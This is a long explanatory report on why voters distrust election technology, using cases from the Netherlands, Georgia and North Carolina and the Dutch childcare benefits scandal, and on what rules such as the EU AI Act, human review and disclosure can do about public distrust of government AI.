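Almost all of these studies are about who may vote and how they cast a ballot. A ban on tabulators or QR codes changes how officials count ballots, and voters may react to it differently. Photo identification is familiar and easy to understand, but many voters couldn't say what their county uses to count ballots.

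Polling suggests that a county that banned tabulators and counted ballots by hand would be moving to a method that fewer voters trust. In October 2024, AP-NORC asked 957 registered voters about different voting methods (*Voters have more confidence in an accurate vote count*, 2024). About half were extremely or very confident in paper ballots that a machine scans, and about half in electronic machines that print a paper receipt. Fewer had that much confidence in ballots that people count by hand. The minority who distrust scanners might still be pleased by the change.

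Only about a third of these voters had much confidence in electronic machines that give no paper receipt. An earlier study, Garnett and Simpson's *American Trust in Voting Technology*, found that people who used electronic voting machines in 2014 and 2016 were less confident than other voters that officials had counted their own vote as intended, and more worried about local hacking. They were no more worried than other voters about elections nationwide, which suggests that the machines contributed to their doubts. But counties don't choose equipment at random, and Garnett and Simpson described their analysis as preliminary.

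Even a reliable finding that people trust paper more wouldn't show that removing machines restores trust. Researchers would need to survey the same places before and after the change, as pollsters could in the Netherlands when it withdrew its machines. They could do this in Georgia, which plans to stop counting QR codes in 2028, by surveying voters there and in neighboring states now and repeating the questions after the switch. They would need several elections to separate the effect of the equipment from the effect of who won.

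### Explaining the safeguards

If much distrust comes from not knowing how elections work, officials may be able to reduce it without a new law. Gaudette and colleagues tested this on more than 8,300 Americans just after the November 2022 midterms. Election officials in Colorado, Georgia, Texas and Los Angeles County supplied short videos they had already made for the public. Some people watched a video about their own state or county's elections, while others watched a car commercial. The researchers asked about trust before and after.

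The official videos raised viewers' trust in their own state's elections by an average of 0.12 points on a four-point scale, about a fifth of the gap between Democrats and Republicans. The gain ranged from 0.07 in Los Angeles County to 0.21 in Texas. In a companion experiment with videos from Arizona and Virginia, Republicans gained about as much as Democrats, or more, and people who started with very low trust responded like everyone else. The Arizona video, which explained procedures, may have reduced belief in fraud slightly more than the Virginia video, which appealed to patriotism.

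Reassurance alone seems to do little. Jennifer Gaudette told the podcast host Matt Grossmann, in *Can we improve trust in elections if the losers don't concede?* (2026), that one of the least effective videos showed Colorado's current secretary of state and a former one, from opposing parties, agreeing that elections were secure without explaining why. Telling people that voting machines aren't connected to the internet and that both parties watch the count was much more persuasive. Gaudette said she also recorded those facts on her phone in her car, without saying that she was a researcher. Her video raised trust as much as a far more polished comedy about Darth Vader's brother trying to take over a polling place, though slightly less than a dull official video from Maricopa County.

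In a later experiment, Boudreau and colleagues tested a federal agency's video that states could reissue under their own names. The state version raised trust in that state's elections by 0.16 points more than the federal version, even though the content was otherwise the same. In another experiment, in the San Francisco Bay Area, three posters about election security had no measurable effect, but two videos did. A video about checking ballots four times worked about twice as well as one that rushed through 48 safeguards. Viewers apparently need an explanation they can follow rather than a long list of protections.

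Explaining safeguards before people hear false claims, known as prebunking, may also help. A study in the United States and Brazil found that it increased confidence in election results and reduced belief in fraud, according to Dartmouth's *Public Trust in Elections Increases With Clear Facts* (2025). One of its experiments, with 2,000 people, compared a plain explanation with one that also warned about conspiracy theories. Belief in false statements was 19.5% among people who received neither, 12.3% with the warning and 10.6% with the plain explanation, Scientific American reported. Brendan Nyhan, a co-author, thinks prebunking works because it teaches people facts they didn't know.

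It is less clear how long the gains last. In the experiment on election-security videos that UC San Diego summarized, they were gone after a week, but *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans Beliefs in Election Integrity* (2026) reports a lasting improvement from factual information. The content and length of the messages may matter, and these results give no reason to assume that the effect of a single 30-second video will last through a disputed election.

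A more serious doubt is that explanations may not work outside surveys, because in everyday life people can ignore them. In the autumn of 2024, Thad Kousser, who also worked on the video experiments, studied a campaign aimed at roughly 148,000 voters around Houston. A machine learning model had identified them as conservatives likely to distrust elections. The campaign sent about half of them texts, postcards, online videos and television spots about how Texas officials enforce election law. When the researchers surveyed about 6,400 of the voters a month after the campaign began, those who had been sent the messages were no more confident in elections generally than the others, and no less likely to think that noncitizens often voted. They may have become slightly more trusting of mail voting, according to Scimex's *For sceptical US conservatives, public information campaigns did not increase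 trust*.

In the video experiments, by contrast, around nine in ten people could recall a detail of the video, and they answered the questions minutes after watching it. The Houston voters may have thrown the postcards away, and they were also hearing claims about fraud from a presidential campaign. Houston is the more realistic test for an election office deciding how to spend its money.

Another field experiment did raise trust, but it also lowered turnout. Before the 2022 midterms, Cao and Athey (2024), in *Voter Confidence and Electoral Participation*, told voters that both parties oversee elections. In a sample of 14,000, the message raised trust by five percentage points and lowered turnout by 1.4 points, mostly among moderate Republicans. Cao and Athey suggest that moderates felt less need to vote once they trusted the election. If that is right, the message reduced turnout more than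 a typical tightening of state voting laws, which Ferroni and Milyo estimate reduces it by about 0.6%.

No study cited here has compared a restriction with an explanation on the same voters. Explanations have done better in experiments on voting machines, since their most persuasive facts are about how the machines work and who monitors them. They are also easy to withdraw if they fail. But they can honestly reassure people only about safeguards that exist. Telling voters that their machines were offline would not have answered the complaint about paperless touchscreens.

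### How a restriction could deepen distrust

A ban might confirm the suspicion behind it. If a legislature outlaws QR codes on ballots, a voter who had never worried about them may conclude that something was wrong with earlier elections. Another voter may think the problem is now fixed. Both reactions are reasonable, and one person could have both, becoming less confident about 2020 and more confident about 2028. A survey covering only the latest election would measure only one of these changes.

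None of the studies above tests this effect. Researchers could do so fairly cheaply by telling one group that a state had banned QR codes because of a security flaw, telling another that it had banned them because voters distrusted them, and telling a third nothing, then asking everyone how much they trust past and future counts. Georgia would be an especially interesting place to run this experiment before its ban takes effect. Gaudette and colleagues note related research showing that politicians who repeat unfounded claims of fraud increase distrust among their supporters. A campaign for a ban could also increase distrust if it relied on such claims, whatever the effect of the ban itself.

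A hand count also delays results, and researchers have tested the effect of delay more directly. *Voters distrust delayed election results, but a prebunking message inoculates against distrust*, by Lockhart, Gaudette and colleagues, reports experiments in which late results made people trust an election less. In state data, Loffredo and Stewart also found a link between slow counting and lower confidence, but only among Republicans. This is a problem for supporters of hand counts, because the voters they most want to reassure seem to be the ones bothered by delays.

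Telling people in advance why results will be late removes much of the distrust. Gaudette still thinks California should change some of its laws to count faster. Explaining a necessary delay helps, but a county that gives up its tabulators has chosen the delay and would have to explain that choice too.

A ban could also lower confidence if officials then make mistakes counting by hand, though nobody has measured by how much. The effect might be small, since the people Jaffe and colleagues surveyed cared little how many errors an audit found. But a visible failure on election night could lower confidence more than errors reported in an audit. *County Election Administration Promotes Voter Confidence in US Elections for Election Losers* (Ritter 2026) finds that well-run county elections narrow the gap in confidence between voters on the winning and losing sides. If so, a restriction that made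 elections run worse would probably reduce confidence most among the losing side's supporters.

A restriction can also alienate people who trusted the old system. This is the best-supported of the possible harms, although the evidence is about voting rules, not machines. The surveys from 2008 to 2024 and the experiment on imaginary elections both found lower confidence among people who opposed the rules in use. Security measures can also divide voters. In the survey by Kousser and colleagues, half of Democrats said that immigration officers at polling places would make them less confident in their local count, while 48% of Republicans said the officers would make them more confident.

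How a legislature passes a restriction may matter as much as what the restriction does. Bowler and Donovan think many Democrats came to distrust photo identification laws because their leaders told them the laws would keep Democrats from voting. They suggest a change both parties had agreed on might win more trust. By that reasoning, requiring every voting machine to leave a paper record is safer than banning tabulators, since majorities of both parties already want paper backups.

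## Whether distrust finds faults that official assessments miss

Few Dutch voters seem to have missed having a paper backup. By 2006 a large majority voted on machines that kept votes only in memory. Nedap, whose machines a German court later rejected, made most of them. Local officials liked the machines because a Dutch ballot paper can list more than 600 candidates, and counting by hand means unfolding every sheet to find one mark.

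### How the Dutch machines passed their tests

Dutch rules from 1997 required a testing institute called TNO to approve each model of voting machine. *Electronic Voting in the Netherlands* (Jacobs and Pieters, 2009) translates the rules on reliability and security, which required a machine to keep its votes through a power cut or the failure of any one component. Its maker also had to prove that vote storage failed no more than once in a million times. The rules barely touched on deliberate manipulation and did not mention recounts. A machine could therefore meet the rules on breakdowns and still be easy to reprogram to move votes from one party to another.

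Outsiders couldn't look for such weaknesses because only TNO saw the source code, and its reports were secret. In 2004 members of parliament asked about the machines because Ireland had doubts about the ones it had bought from Nedap. According to *Netherlands*, a history by the National Democratic Institute (NDI), an American nonprofit, the minister replied that "a lot of attention has always been paid to the reliability" of the machines. This was true, but it didn't answer a question about security.

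Amsterdam first used voting machines in March 2006. Rop Gonggrijp, a well-known hacker who voted there, distrusted what he saw and founded a group called We Don't Trust Voting Computers. It bought two Nedap machines from a city council and took them apart. Gonggrijp, Hengeveld and colleagues (2006) reported that anyone with brief access to a machine before an election could replace its software and control the result almost undetectably. They made a machine play chess to show that it was an ordinary computer. They also found that radio signals from an unaltered machine could reveal, from several meters away, how a person was voting. On October 4, seven weeks before a general election, they demonstrated the problems on national television.

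The government replaced the memory chips, sealed the machines and asked the intelligence service to test them. According to NDI, the service thought the risk to secrecy from Nedap's machines was fairly remote and easy to fix. But it found that a rival touchscreen model leaked far more, so that someone outside the polling station might reconstruct the whole screen. Three weeks before the election, the minister suspended that model, which affected about 10% of voters. The service found this serious fault only after campaigners had told it where to look.

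Ballot secrecy also decided the legal outcome. An interviewee involved in the dispute explained in *Trust and distrust in electoral technologies* (Duenas-Cid, 2024) that the Dutch constitution protects the secrecy of the vote but not the integrity of the count. The campaigners had to show that the machines violated the constitution, and the interviewee thought they would have lost in court without the radio signals. NDI reports that a district court withdrew approval from all Nedap machines on October 1, 2007, and that the approval rules were no longer in force three weeks later.

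A government commission, which included Jacobs, suggested machines that would print a ballot for the voter to check. But a prototype with enough shielding to block the signals weighed almost 100 kilograms, and testing thousands of such machines for leaks looked impractical. In May 2008 the government returned to paper ballots and hand counting. If the old machines had given off no signals, the Netherlands might have kept them, even though nobody could check their totals.

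### What Dutch voters thought

Surveys suggest that most Dutch voters never came to doubt voting machines, although *E-Voting in the Netherlands* (Loeber 2008) describes a move from "general acceptance to general doubt in two years". That description may be accurate for experts and ministers. Duenas-Cid cites an analysis of the national election studies, in which the share of voters with high trust in the machines fell from 84% in 2006 to 69% in 2010. In 2010, 47% still preferred machines and 24% preferred paper. When asked which method was more trustworthy, 27% chose machines, 22% chose paper, and about half chose neither.

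The 84% may understate trust before the television broadcast, because the 2006 study accompanied an election held after it. Trust can't have fallen far by then, though, because Statistics Netherlands' *Voters prefer computer to red pencil* (2007) reported that voters considered the machines the most reliable way to vote.

Dutch voters had what Norris calls credulous trust. If the government had waited for public suspicion before checking the machines, it would have waited a long time, and following the polls would have meant keeping them. Many municipalities wanted the machines back anyway. One interviewee told Duenas-Cid that local officials regarded the threat as "a fairy theory". The officials were right that the harm was hypothetical, but the machines, like Diebold's touchscreens, kept no record that would have revealed any harm.

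### Real weaknesses and false claims in Georgia

In Georgia, people distrusted the same voting machines for both sound and unsound reasons. A group of voters and activists sued over the state's paperless touchscreens in 2017 and later extended the suit to the ballot-marking devices that replaced them. The court let two computer scientists, J. Alex Halderman of the University of Michigan and Drew Springall of Auburn University, test a device. After about 12 weeks' worth of work, they reported in July 2021 that nearly every part an attacker might reach had weaknesses. The worst could let malicious software spread from a county's central computer to all of the county's devices. The court kept the report sealed for two years, but CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, listed nine weaknesses in a 2022 advisory and said they should be mitigated as soon as possible.

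Federally accredited laboratories had tested the device repeatedly, and both the EAC and Georgia had certified it. According to Halderman, the EAC said that none of the weaknesses violated its certification requirements. As in the Dutch case, a machine could comply with a standard that didn't cover the attack people feared. The EAC (2022) announced that testing under its newer standard would include penetration testing, in which experts try to break in.

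Dominion, the manufacturer, hired the nonprofit research organization MITRE to review the findings. MITRE's *Independent Technical Review* (2022) accepted that the attacks would work technically but called them "operationally infeasible" in a real election. It judged that five of the six could affect only a few votes on one device at a time, and that access controls would stop the sixth. MITRE had not examined the equipment, and it stated in a footnote that it assumed "strict and effective controlled access" to Dominion's hardware and software.

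That assumption was already false. In early 2021, election staff in Georgia's Coffee County had repeatedly let into their office outsiders working for allies of Donald Trump who hoped to prove fraud. The outsiders copied the software and passed it on, which made a real attack easier because anyone with a copy could practice on it. More than 25 security experts asked MITRE to retract its report. Raffensperger cited the report as proof that "voting machines do not flip votes" (Georgia Secretary of State's *Raffensperger Update to MITRE Report* (2023)). MITRE had only assessed whether certain attacks were practical, which couldn't prove how the machines would behave in every election.

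The weaknesses don't support the claim that machines switched votes in 2020. Halderman knew of no evidence that anyone had exploited them, though the equipment he tested held no data from past elections, so it couldn't have contained traces of an attack. Georgia's 2020 hand count is better evidence against the claim, because it reduced Joe Biden's machine-count lead of 12,780 votes by only 496, according to WABE's *AP Declares Biden Winner In Georgia After Audit Confirms Results*.

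The hand count could not rule out misprinted ballots, and neither can any other check of paper ballots. University of Georgia researchers watched people vote that November and found that 51% barely glanced at their ballots even after poll workers prompted them. But nobody has produced evidence of fraud, and the lack of a perfect check is not evidence of it. Halderman asks people to distinguish the claim that someone could hack the machines, which the evidence supports, from the claim that someone did.

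Both sides have blurred that distinction. ABC News' *Judge in long-running lawsuit declines to block the use of Georgia's voting* reports that conspiracy theorists seized on Halderman's findings. When Judge Amy Totenberg ended the lawsuit in March 2025, Raffensperger called her ruling a "resounding vindication" of Georgia's elections. But she had ruled that the plaintiffs lacked standing because they hadn't proved that the problems harmed their own votes. She therefore couldn't rule on whether the system was secure, though she said the plaintiffs' work had revealed "substantial concerns" about its security.

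Georgia still hadn't installed Dominion's software updates in August 2026, when a Princeton researcher used AI to scan public databases and exploit a known weakness (Groves (2026), in *Georgia passed on election upgrades. A Princeton researcher exploited weakness in system*). As in the Netherlands, the issue was ballot secrecy. A flaw in the equipment can allow someone to match voters to their ballots, according to ABC News' *The secret ballot has been an article of faith in US elections* (2026). Officials said they had taken steps to prevent this, but some advocates wanted them to do more. In October, less than two weeks before early voting began, the State Election Board's executive director asked the Trump administration to examine the machines and prohibit counting from QR codes (Groves (2026), in *Georgia board asks Trump administration to investigate voting machines*).

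### Distrust without a fault

Experiments show that false claims can create distrust by themselves. In *The Effects of Unsubstantiated Claims of Voter Fraud on Confidence in Elections*, Berlinski, Doyle and colleagues showed tweets to more than 4,000 Americans after the 2018 midterms. Some saw politicians allege fraud without evidence, some saw such claims followed by fact-checks, and others saw unrelated tweets. The fraud claims lowered confidence in elections, mainly among Republicans and people who approved of Trump, but didn't reduce support for democracy itself. The fact-checks did not measurably restore the lost confidence.

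Democrats can react in a similar way. In *Conspiracy Theories, Election Rigging, and Support for Democratic Norms* (2020), Albertson and Guiler report an experiment they ran just before and on the day of the 2016 election. Some participants read that Russia would tamper with the election, and others read that the Democratic Party would. These claims lowered people's confidence in democratic institutions, and the effect depended on their party. Clayton, Davis and colleagues found in *Elite Rhetoric Can Undermine Democratic Norms* (2021) that Trump's tweets attacking the 2020 election reduced trust among his supporters. These were short experiments, and most participants had already heard similar claims, so they don't measure how much distrust years of repetition produce.

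No machine became less accurate during any of these experiments. In the Netherlands, by contrast, most voters kept their trust after a flaw was demonstrated on national television. One likely reason is that no major Dutch party gained from spreading distrust. Duenas-Cid's interviewees thought few people felt robbed of an election because proportional representation gives even small parties seats. Public distrust may therefore depend more on who promotes it than on whether a machine has a fault.

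### North Carolina tests signature software

Distrust can also lead a legislature to adopt a technology. Many Republicans in North Carolina had mistrusted absentee voting since 2020 (WFAE, 2023), and a bill that tightened the rules for it included a trial of signature-matching software. Ten counties tested the software on mail ballots from the 2024 primary. Under the state election director's instructions, *Numbered Memo 2024-04* (Brinson Bell, 2024), the software first compared the signature on each envelope with one on file. If it found no match, the county's election board compared the signatures in a public meeting. The results could not affect whether any ballot counted.

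The software flagged 239 of 2,235 ballots, and people found only six of those signatures unacceptable, according to Carolina Public Press. In Rowan County, it flagged 24 of 308, and staff accepted all but one. The flagged voters there had an average age of 67, and the county's election director said their handwriting had become shakier. The software also had trouble with signatures that extended outside the box and with comparing ink signatures to those written on electronic pads at motor vehicle offices.

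The other 233 signatures may not all have been genuine. The boards could reject a signature only if they found multiple obvious differences beyond a reasonable doubt, so a competent forgery might have passed. But even if people correct every mistake, the number of flags matters because the boards have to review the flagged ballots in public meetings. About 5% of North Carolina's voters normally vote by mail in presidential elections. With 5.7 million voters, as in 2024, that would be 285,000 mail ballots, and the boards would have to review about 30,000 of them.

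The pilot revealed the reliability problem that critics of such software had worried about before any voter lost a ballot to it, which is a point in favor of official assessments. The pilot was much less useful for anyone worried about forged ballots, because under the memo nobody reviewed the other 1,996 envelopes once the software had accepted their signatures. To learn how many forgeries the software lets through, the state would have to mix in some forged signatures and count how many it accepts.

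### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials defended their decisions for years while parents told them the decisions were wrong. The Dutch tax authority pays parents part of their childcare costs in advance and can reclaim the money later. During the 2010s it wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters or demanded far too much back. A parent who couldn't document a small contribution of her own might have to repay a whole year's benefit, often more than €10,000.

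Software was one part of this. From 2013 the authority used a model trained on past cases to give each application a risk score, and officials examined the highest-scoring applications. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that not having Dutch nationality could raise the score, and that officials weren't told why a score was high. Human investigators also stopped payments to all the clients of childcare agencies they suspected, regardless of each family's risk score. The harsh repayment rule came from the authority's reading of the law, so a more accurate model would not have prevented the scandal.

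The parents made specific complaints, saying that they had used the childcare, paid for it and sent in the documents. In 2017, the National Ombudsman criticized the tax authority's treatment of 232 families, and one of the authority's own legal advisers warned in a memo that it had acted wrongly and should compensate parents. Parliament didn't see the memo until 2020. The country's highest administrative court upheld the strict repayment rule until October 2019. Most other people learned of the problem from journalists, who began covering it in 2018. In December 2020, a parliamentary inquiry found that parents had suffered an unprecedented injustice and blamed the courts and parliament as well as the tax authority. The government resigned the next month.

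The officials' assurances were wrong long before distrust became widespread. As with the Dutch voting machines, a poll of the general public would not have revealed the fault, though a survey of parents whose benefits the authority had stopped probably would have.

### Tests for informative distrust

Distrust is evidence of a fault only if it is more likely to arise when there is a fault than when there isn't. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one voting system in ten has a serious weakness, and that politicians in a bitterly divided state attack 60% of the weak systems and 50% of the sound ones. An attack then raises the chance that a system is weak only from 10% to about 12%. Now suppose that outside experts find and confirm a specific flaw in 40% of weak systems and wrongly report a flaw in 1% of sound ones. Such a report raises the chance from 10% to about 82%. A legislator should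 therefore ask how easily the same distrust could have arisen around a sound machine.

Four tests help to answer that question:

1. The critics make a specific claim that somebody else can check. "A person with brief access can replace the software" is such a claim, while "nobody trusts the machines" is not.
2. Someone who doesn't depend on the critics or the institution confirms it.
3. The critics change their minds when evidence goes against them.
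4. The official measurement covers the event they fear. If it doesn't, a good result is no answer to them.

The table applies all but the third, which concerns the critics more than the claim.

| Claim | Could others check it? | Did anyone independent confirm it? | Did official measurement cover the feared event? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers could reprogram Dutch voting machines | Yes, once the campaigners had bought two | Experts accepted it, and the intelligence service confirmed a related secrecy problem | No. The tests were mostly about breakdowns |
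| Attackers could alter votes on Georgia's devices | Yes, with a court's permission | Yes, CISA did | Not at certification. Audits cover changed codes but not misprinted text |
| Machines switched enough votes in Georgia to defeat Trump in 2020 | Yes, by counting the paper | No. The hand count contradicted it | Mostly |
| Signature software wrongly flags genuine voters | Yes | Yes, North Carolina's county boards did | Yes, in the pilot |
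| The tax authority wrongly treated Dutch parents as fraudsters | Yes, but the authority held most of the records | Yes, the ombudsman and later parliament did | Apparently not. The courts checked decisions against the same harsh rule |

Jay DeLancy, who runs the Voter Integrity Project in North Carolina, is a good example of the third test. He had urged legislators to fund signature verification in 2018, but after reading the pilot's results he told Carolina Public Press that "it's just not going to work". His earlier worry about mail ballots deserves more attention because he was willing to give up his own remedy. Still, the test can mislead, because a stubborn person may be right, as the Dutch parents were when the courts ruled against them.

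Legislators should apply the tests to officials' claims too. Raffensperger's claim that machines don't flip votes was specific, but MITRE couldn't confirm it without examining a machine. The Dutch minister's assurance in 2004 fails the fourth test.

The first two tests are unfair to critics who can't get the evidence. Gonggrijp's group could buy voting machines, but Halderman needed a court order to examine one. Dutch parents who asked for their files received pages that the tax authority had blacked out. If an institution withholds what critics need to check a claim, it can't reasonably fault them for lacking proof.

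A distrustful person who fails the tests isn't necessarily wrong, either. In 1998 Hans Janmaat, a far-right Dutch politician, claimed that the voting machines were rigged to reduce his party's number of seats. He seems to have had no evidence, and his claim was probably false. But the machines had kept no record that anyone could use to refute it, and eight years later Gonggrijp's group showed that someone could have programmed them to do what he alleged.

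## What AI rules can do when distrust and measured risk differ

Because ballots are secret, even a better-designed voting machine can keep only limited records, and a voter can't ask the election office how it counted her ballot. Most AI decisions have no such limit. A benefits agency can file the software's output under the claimant's name, and if she complains, an official can work through her case again. Rules for AI can therefore rely more than election rules on correcting individual decisions, although some predictions, such as whether a person would have committed fraud, can't be checked this way.

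Few AI decisions have a winning and a losing party, so distrust of a benefits agency's software is less likely than distrust of voting machines to fade after the next election. Party may still matter a little. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026), based on a survey by the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy democracies, reports that people who trust their government are more optimistic about its use of AI. Americans' trust in their government depends heavily on which party runs it. The link between trust and optimism holds for individuals but not for whole countries. In Norway, where trust in government is high, more than 40% of people had low confidence in the government's use of AI.

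AI systems also change faster than voting machines. A county may use the same tabulators for ten years, whereas a company may replace the model behind a chatbot several times a year. A good test result for one version is weak evidence about an untested one, so a rule that relies on testing has to require new tests after major changes.

People who distrust an AI tool may really distrust the company that made it or the agency that uses it. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies and found that attitudes depend on what the AI is for and on trust in the institution behind it. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) likewise concludes that trust in AI varies across systems, people and contexts. A more accurate chatbot won't satisfy parents who object to a company making money from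 their children's lessons.

### Experiments on trust in AI decisions

Signature checks are the closest link between the election research and AI. *Signed, Sealed, Counted?* used survey experiments to test whether people object to software helping check mail ballots. Respondents trusted automated and non-automated checks about equally. They had no clear idea of the threshold at which a ballot should fail. When mistakes happened, they blamed election officials more than algorithms, though this depended on the kind of mistake and the respondent's party. An election office therefore can't expect to escape blame for errors made by software it buys.

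For *In cyber we trust?* (2025), Murray and Albert surveyed 800 American adults in the summer of 2022, half of them registered to vote, about how polling places check voters in. Some read about a polling place with an electronic poll book (a digital list of eligible voters), and others read about a paper one. Those who read about the electronic version rated the election's legitimacy 0.24 points lower on a scale from 0 to 10, after adjusting for how fair people thought the procedure was. This result was on the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.052), and it was weaker without the adjustment (p = 0.11). In a second experiment, letting voters identify themselves by face or fingerprint made no clear difference.

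Even the small effect of the poll book is doubtful. More than 40% of the participants failed a question about what they had just read, and the researchers excluded them. Of the 473 who remained in the first experiment, 304 had read about the electronic poll book and only 169 about the paper one. The research plan had assumed groups of equal size. If they started out that way, the paper group lost many more people than the electronic group, and those who remained may not have been comparable.

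Perceived fairness had a much stronger link with legitimacy. Each extra point of perceived fairness was associated with about 0.8 more points of legitimacy. But Murray and Albert measured perceived fairness without varying it, and someone who approves of an election will tend to call it both fair and legitimate.

Governments often hope that a list of safeguards will persuade people to trust their AI projects. Kleizen, van Dooren and Verhoest tested this in two experiments in Belgium, reported in *Governmental AI projects and perceived trustworthiness*. Every participant read about three government AI projects, which would detect potholes, select tax returns for inspection, and track crowds through their phones so that ambulances could be stationed where they were needed. They also read that independent experts had questions about privacy, and that it wasn't always clear why AI reached a decision.

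Some participants then read assurances. In the first experiment, which had 12 groups, the assurances covered legal supervision, explainable decisions and limits on data. In the second, which had eight groups, the government promised to check for discrimination, store data securely and have trained staff review the AI's output before any final decision.

The assurances barely changed people's trust in the projects, their support for them or their willingness to share data. Preliminary results in *Considering fairness in a broader sense* show no significant differences from the control group in the first experiment. Existing attitudes predicted people's answers far better than the assurances did. People who worried about privacy were more negative on all three measures, and those who had experienced discrimination reported lower trust and support. A paragraph about safeguards is unlikely to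 outweigh an experience like that of one participant, who had lost benefits "because the computer had accidentally switched a date".

Warnings seem to have a stronger effect than assurances. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, showed 1,198 people in the UK descriptions of tax, welfare and bail decisions in which either officials did all the work or AI did part of it. When the descriptions covered only the benefits of AI, trust in government was 3.71 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.21 when officials did the work alone. But people also felt less in control of government, with a score for loss of control of about 4.5, compared with 4.14.

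Other participants read about the same benefits plus one of three risks: the government might become unable to manage without AI, its decisions might be hard to contest, or nobody might be able to see how the AI reached them. Each warning raised the loss-of-control score to about 5.4 and lowered trust below the level for human officials. Roughly two-thirds of those who read a warning wanted the state to use less AI.

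The two studies are compatible. The Belgian participants had already read about experts' doubts, so the assurances had to overcome those doubts. The British participants had to keep each description open for at least 30 seconds and answered the questions straight afterwards, so a warning probably has a smaller effect in ordinary life. The British experiment also doesn't show whether a right to contest decisions would raise trust, because none of its participants read about such a right.

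### The EU AI Act and acceptable risk

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, tries to create trust by regulating risk. It bans a few uses of AI and sets extra duties for high-risk ones, such as helping to decide who gets public benefits. The maker of a high-risk system must establish that it meets the requirements and put a CE mark on it, like the one on toys, before selling it. Outside bodies assess some systems, but for most high-risk uses the maker assesses the system itself.

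In *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023) argued that the European Commission had confused trustworthiness with acceptable risk in its 2021 draft of the act. The Commission promised trustworthy AI in that draft but mainly asked whether a system's remaining risks were acceptable.

Tests might show that a benefits agency's software wrongly refuses 1% of claims, but somebody still has to decide whether 1% is too many. That depends on how much a wrongful refusal hurts people and what the agency would do without the software. The draft left much of that judgment to companies that wanted to sell such software.

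A system can also be low-risk when it is sold and still not deserve trust in use. If the agency ignores complaints, the 1% who are wrongly refused have no remedy, and claimants have good reason for distrust even though the software meets its standard. Laux and colleagues argue that institutions have to maintain trustworthiness through checks, communication and accountability, rather than treat it as something a product acquires once.

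They also warn that companies can gain trust without deserving it. People may be reassured to hear that a human is involved, even if that person has almost no influence on the result. The outside bodies that certify AI systems earn fees from the companies they assess, and a company that can choose its certifier may choose a lenient one.

*How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment* reads the Act more favorably, as dividing the work of judging AI between experts and everyone else. Few bus passengers inspect the brakes, so they rely on signs that someone competent has. The CE mark is meant to be such a sign, with regulators supervising the process behind it. This reply is fair if regulators withdraw the mark from systems that fail. The final law also answers part of the criticism by letting people affected by certain high-risk decisions ask for an explanation of the AI's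 role, but makers still judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

It is unclear whether certification will make Europeans trust AI more. Laux and colleagues found no study of EU citizens that met their criteria. The Belgian experiments provide some evidence. Kleizen and colleagues based their assurances on the EU's own guidelines for trustworthy AI, and the assurances had little effect. That is no reason to abandon the safeguards, because Kleizen and colleagues suggest that such guidelines may do more to prevent scandals than to win people over quickly.

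The OECD survey is more encouraging about regulation as a whole. Confidence that the government would regulate new technology appropriately was more strongly linked to optimism about government AI than any other attitude to government that the survey measured. This is only a correlation, and people who think well of their government may rate it highly on everything.

### Choosing a rule

Legislators who face public distrust of an AI system can ban it or leave it alone, but they can also limit what it decides, suspend it for a time, or require human review, disclosure, an audit or a right to appeal.

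A full ban works best when nothing has to take the system's place. The AI Act bans social scoring, in which an organization rates people's behavior and then treats some of them badly in unrelated matters. European governments have little need for social scoring, so they lose little from the ban. But if signature software is banned, somebody still has to check the signatures. None of the studies here surveyed the same people before and after a ban on an AI system. If such bans work like divisive voting laws, opponents might lose as much confidence as supporters gain.

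Forbidding AI to make the final decision is closer to what people tell researchers they want. *How do citizens perceive the use of Artificial Intelligence* reports three UK studies in which people preferred AI that advises politicians, experts and citizens over AI that decides by itself. Spain adopted such a policy for its courts in June 2024, allowing them to use AI to summarize documents but not to decide anything without human oversight. The policy may well help confidence in the courts. In one experiment that Laux and colleagues reviewed, Americans expected an algorithmic judge to be quicker and cheaper than a human judge but were less willing to bring a case before one. The policy's effect on harm depends on whether the human judge thinks about the case or copies the software's answer.

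A requirement for human review is meant to ensure that somebody thinks about each case. *AI Literacy for Legal AI Systems* (2025) explains that the AI Act's article on human oversight specifically mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. The main obstacle to careful review is the number of cases. An official with 200 cases in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes case-by-case approval as the strongest form of human control but also the slowest, and warns that it becomes a rubber stamp when there are too many cases. It recommends reserving this approval for high-value decisions and vulnerable people.

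Officials rely less on AI software if they have to make their own decision before seeing its recommendation. But people trust systems with this step less and prefer those without it, according to research cited in *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026). The public may also be satisfied with weak review. Laux and colleagues describe an experiment in Japan in which more people trusted an AI-assisted nursing care plan when they learned that a human was still involved. A human would still be involved even if that person approved every plan after a quick glance.

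Suspending a system until it passes a stated test makes sense when nobody has measured the risk and waiting does little harm. In December 2020, New York State suspended facial recognition and other biometric identification in schools while officials studied issues such as privacy and accuracy. In September 2023, after a critical report, the education commissioner banned facial recognition but let school districts decide about other biometric tools, such as fingerprint readers. The suspension prevented harm in the meantime and led to separate rules for different tools. But it lasted almost three years, which shows why such a study needs a deadline. The suspension's effect on parents' confidence is unknown.

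Disclosure takes little effort, but it reduces harm only if someone can act on the information. A Dutch algorithm register, a public list of software that officials use, includes Avola, a tool that helps caseworkers decide on benefits. According to the entry, Avola gives advice and the caseworker makes the final decision. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) describes how that safeguard could fail if a data check went wrong and the caseworker assumed that Avola simply applies the law, so that an eligible person lost benefits. Readers of the register can't tell whether this ever happens. They could judge better if officials also published how often caseworkers overrule the tool and how often it is wrong.

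Disclosure can also lower trust. Laux and colleagues note that when the UK began publishing annual reports on animal experiments to be more open, public mistrust of scientists seems only to have grown. *Explaining why the computer says no* (2023) found that explaining a decision had a stronger effect on trust than making the algorithm accessible, though the effects varied with the kind of decision. An explanation can also help reduce harm. If an agency tells a claimant that it would have approved her claim had her monthly income been €40 lower, she can check the figure against her pay slips without knowing anything about the software.

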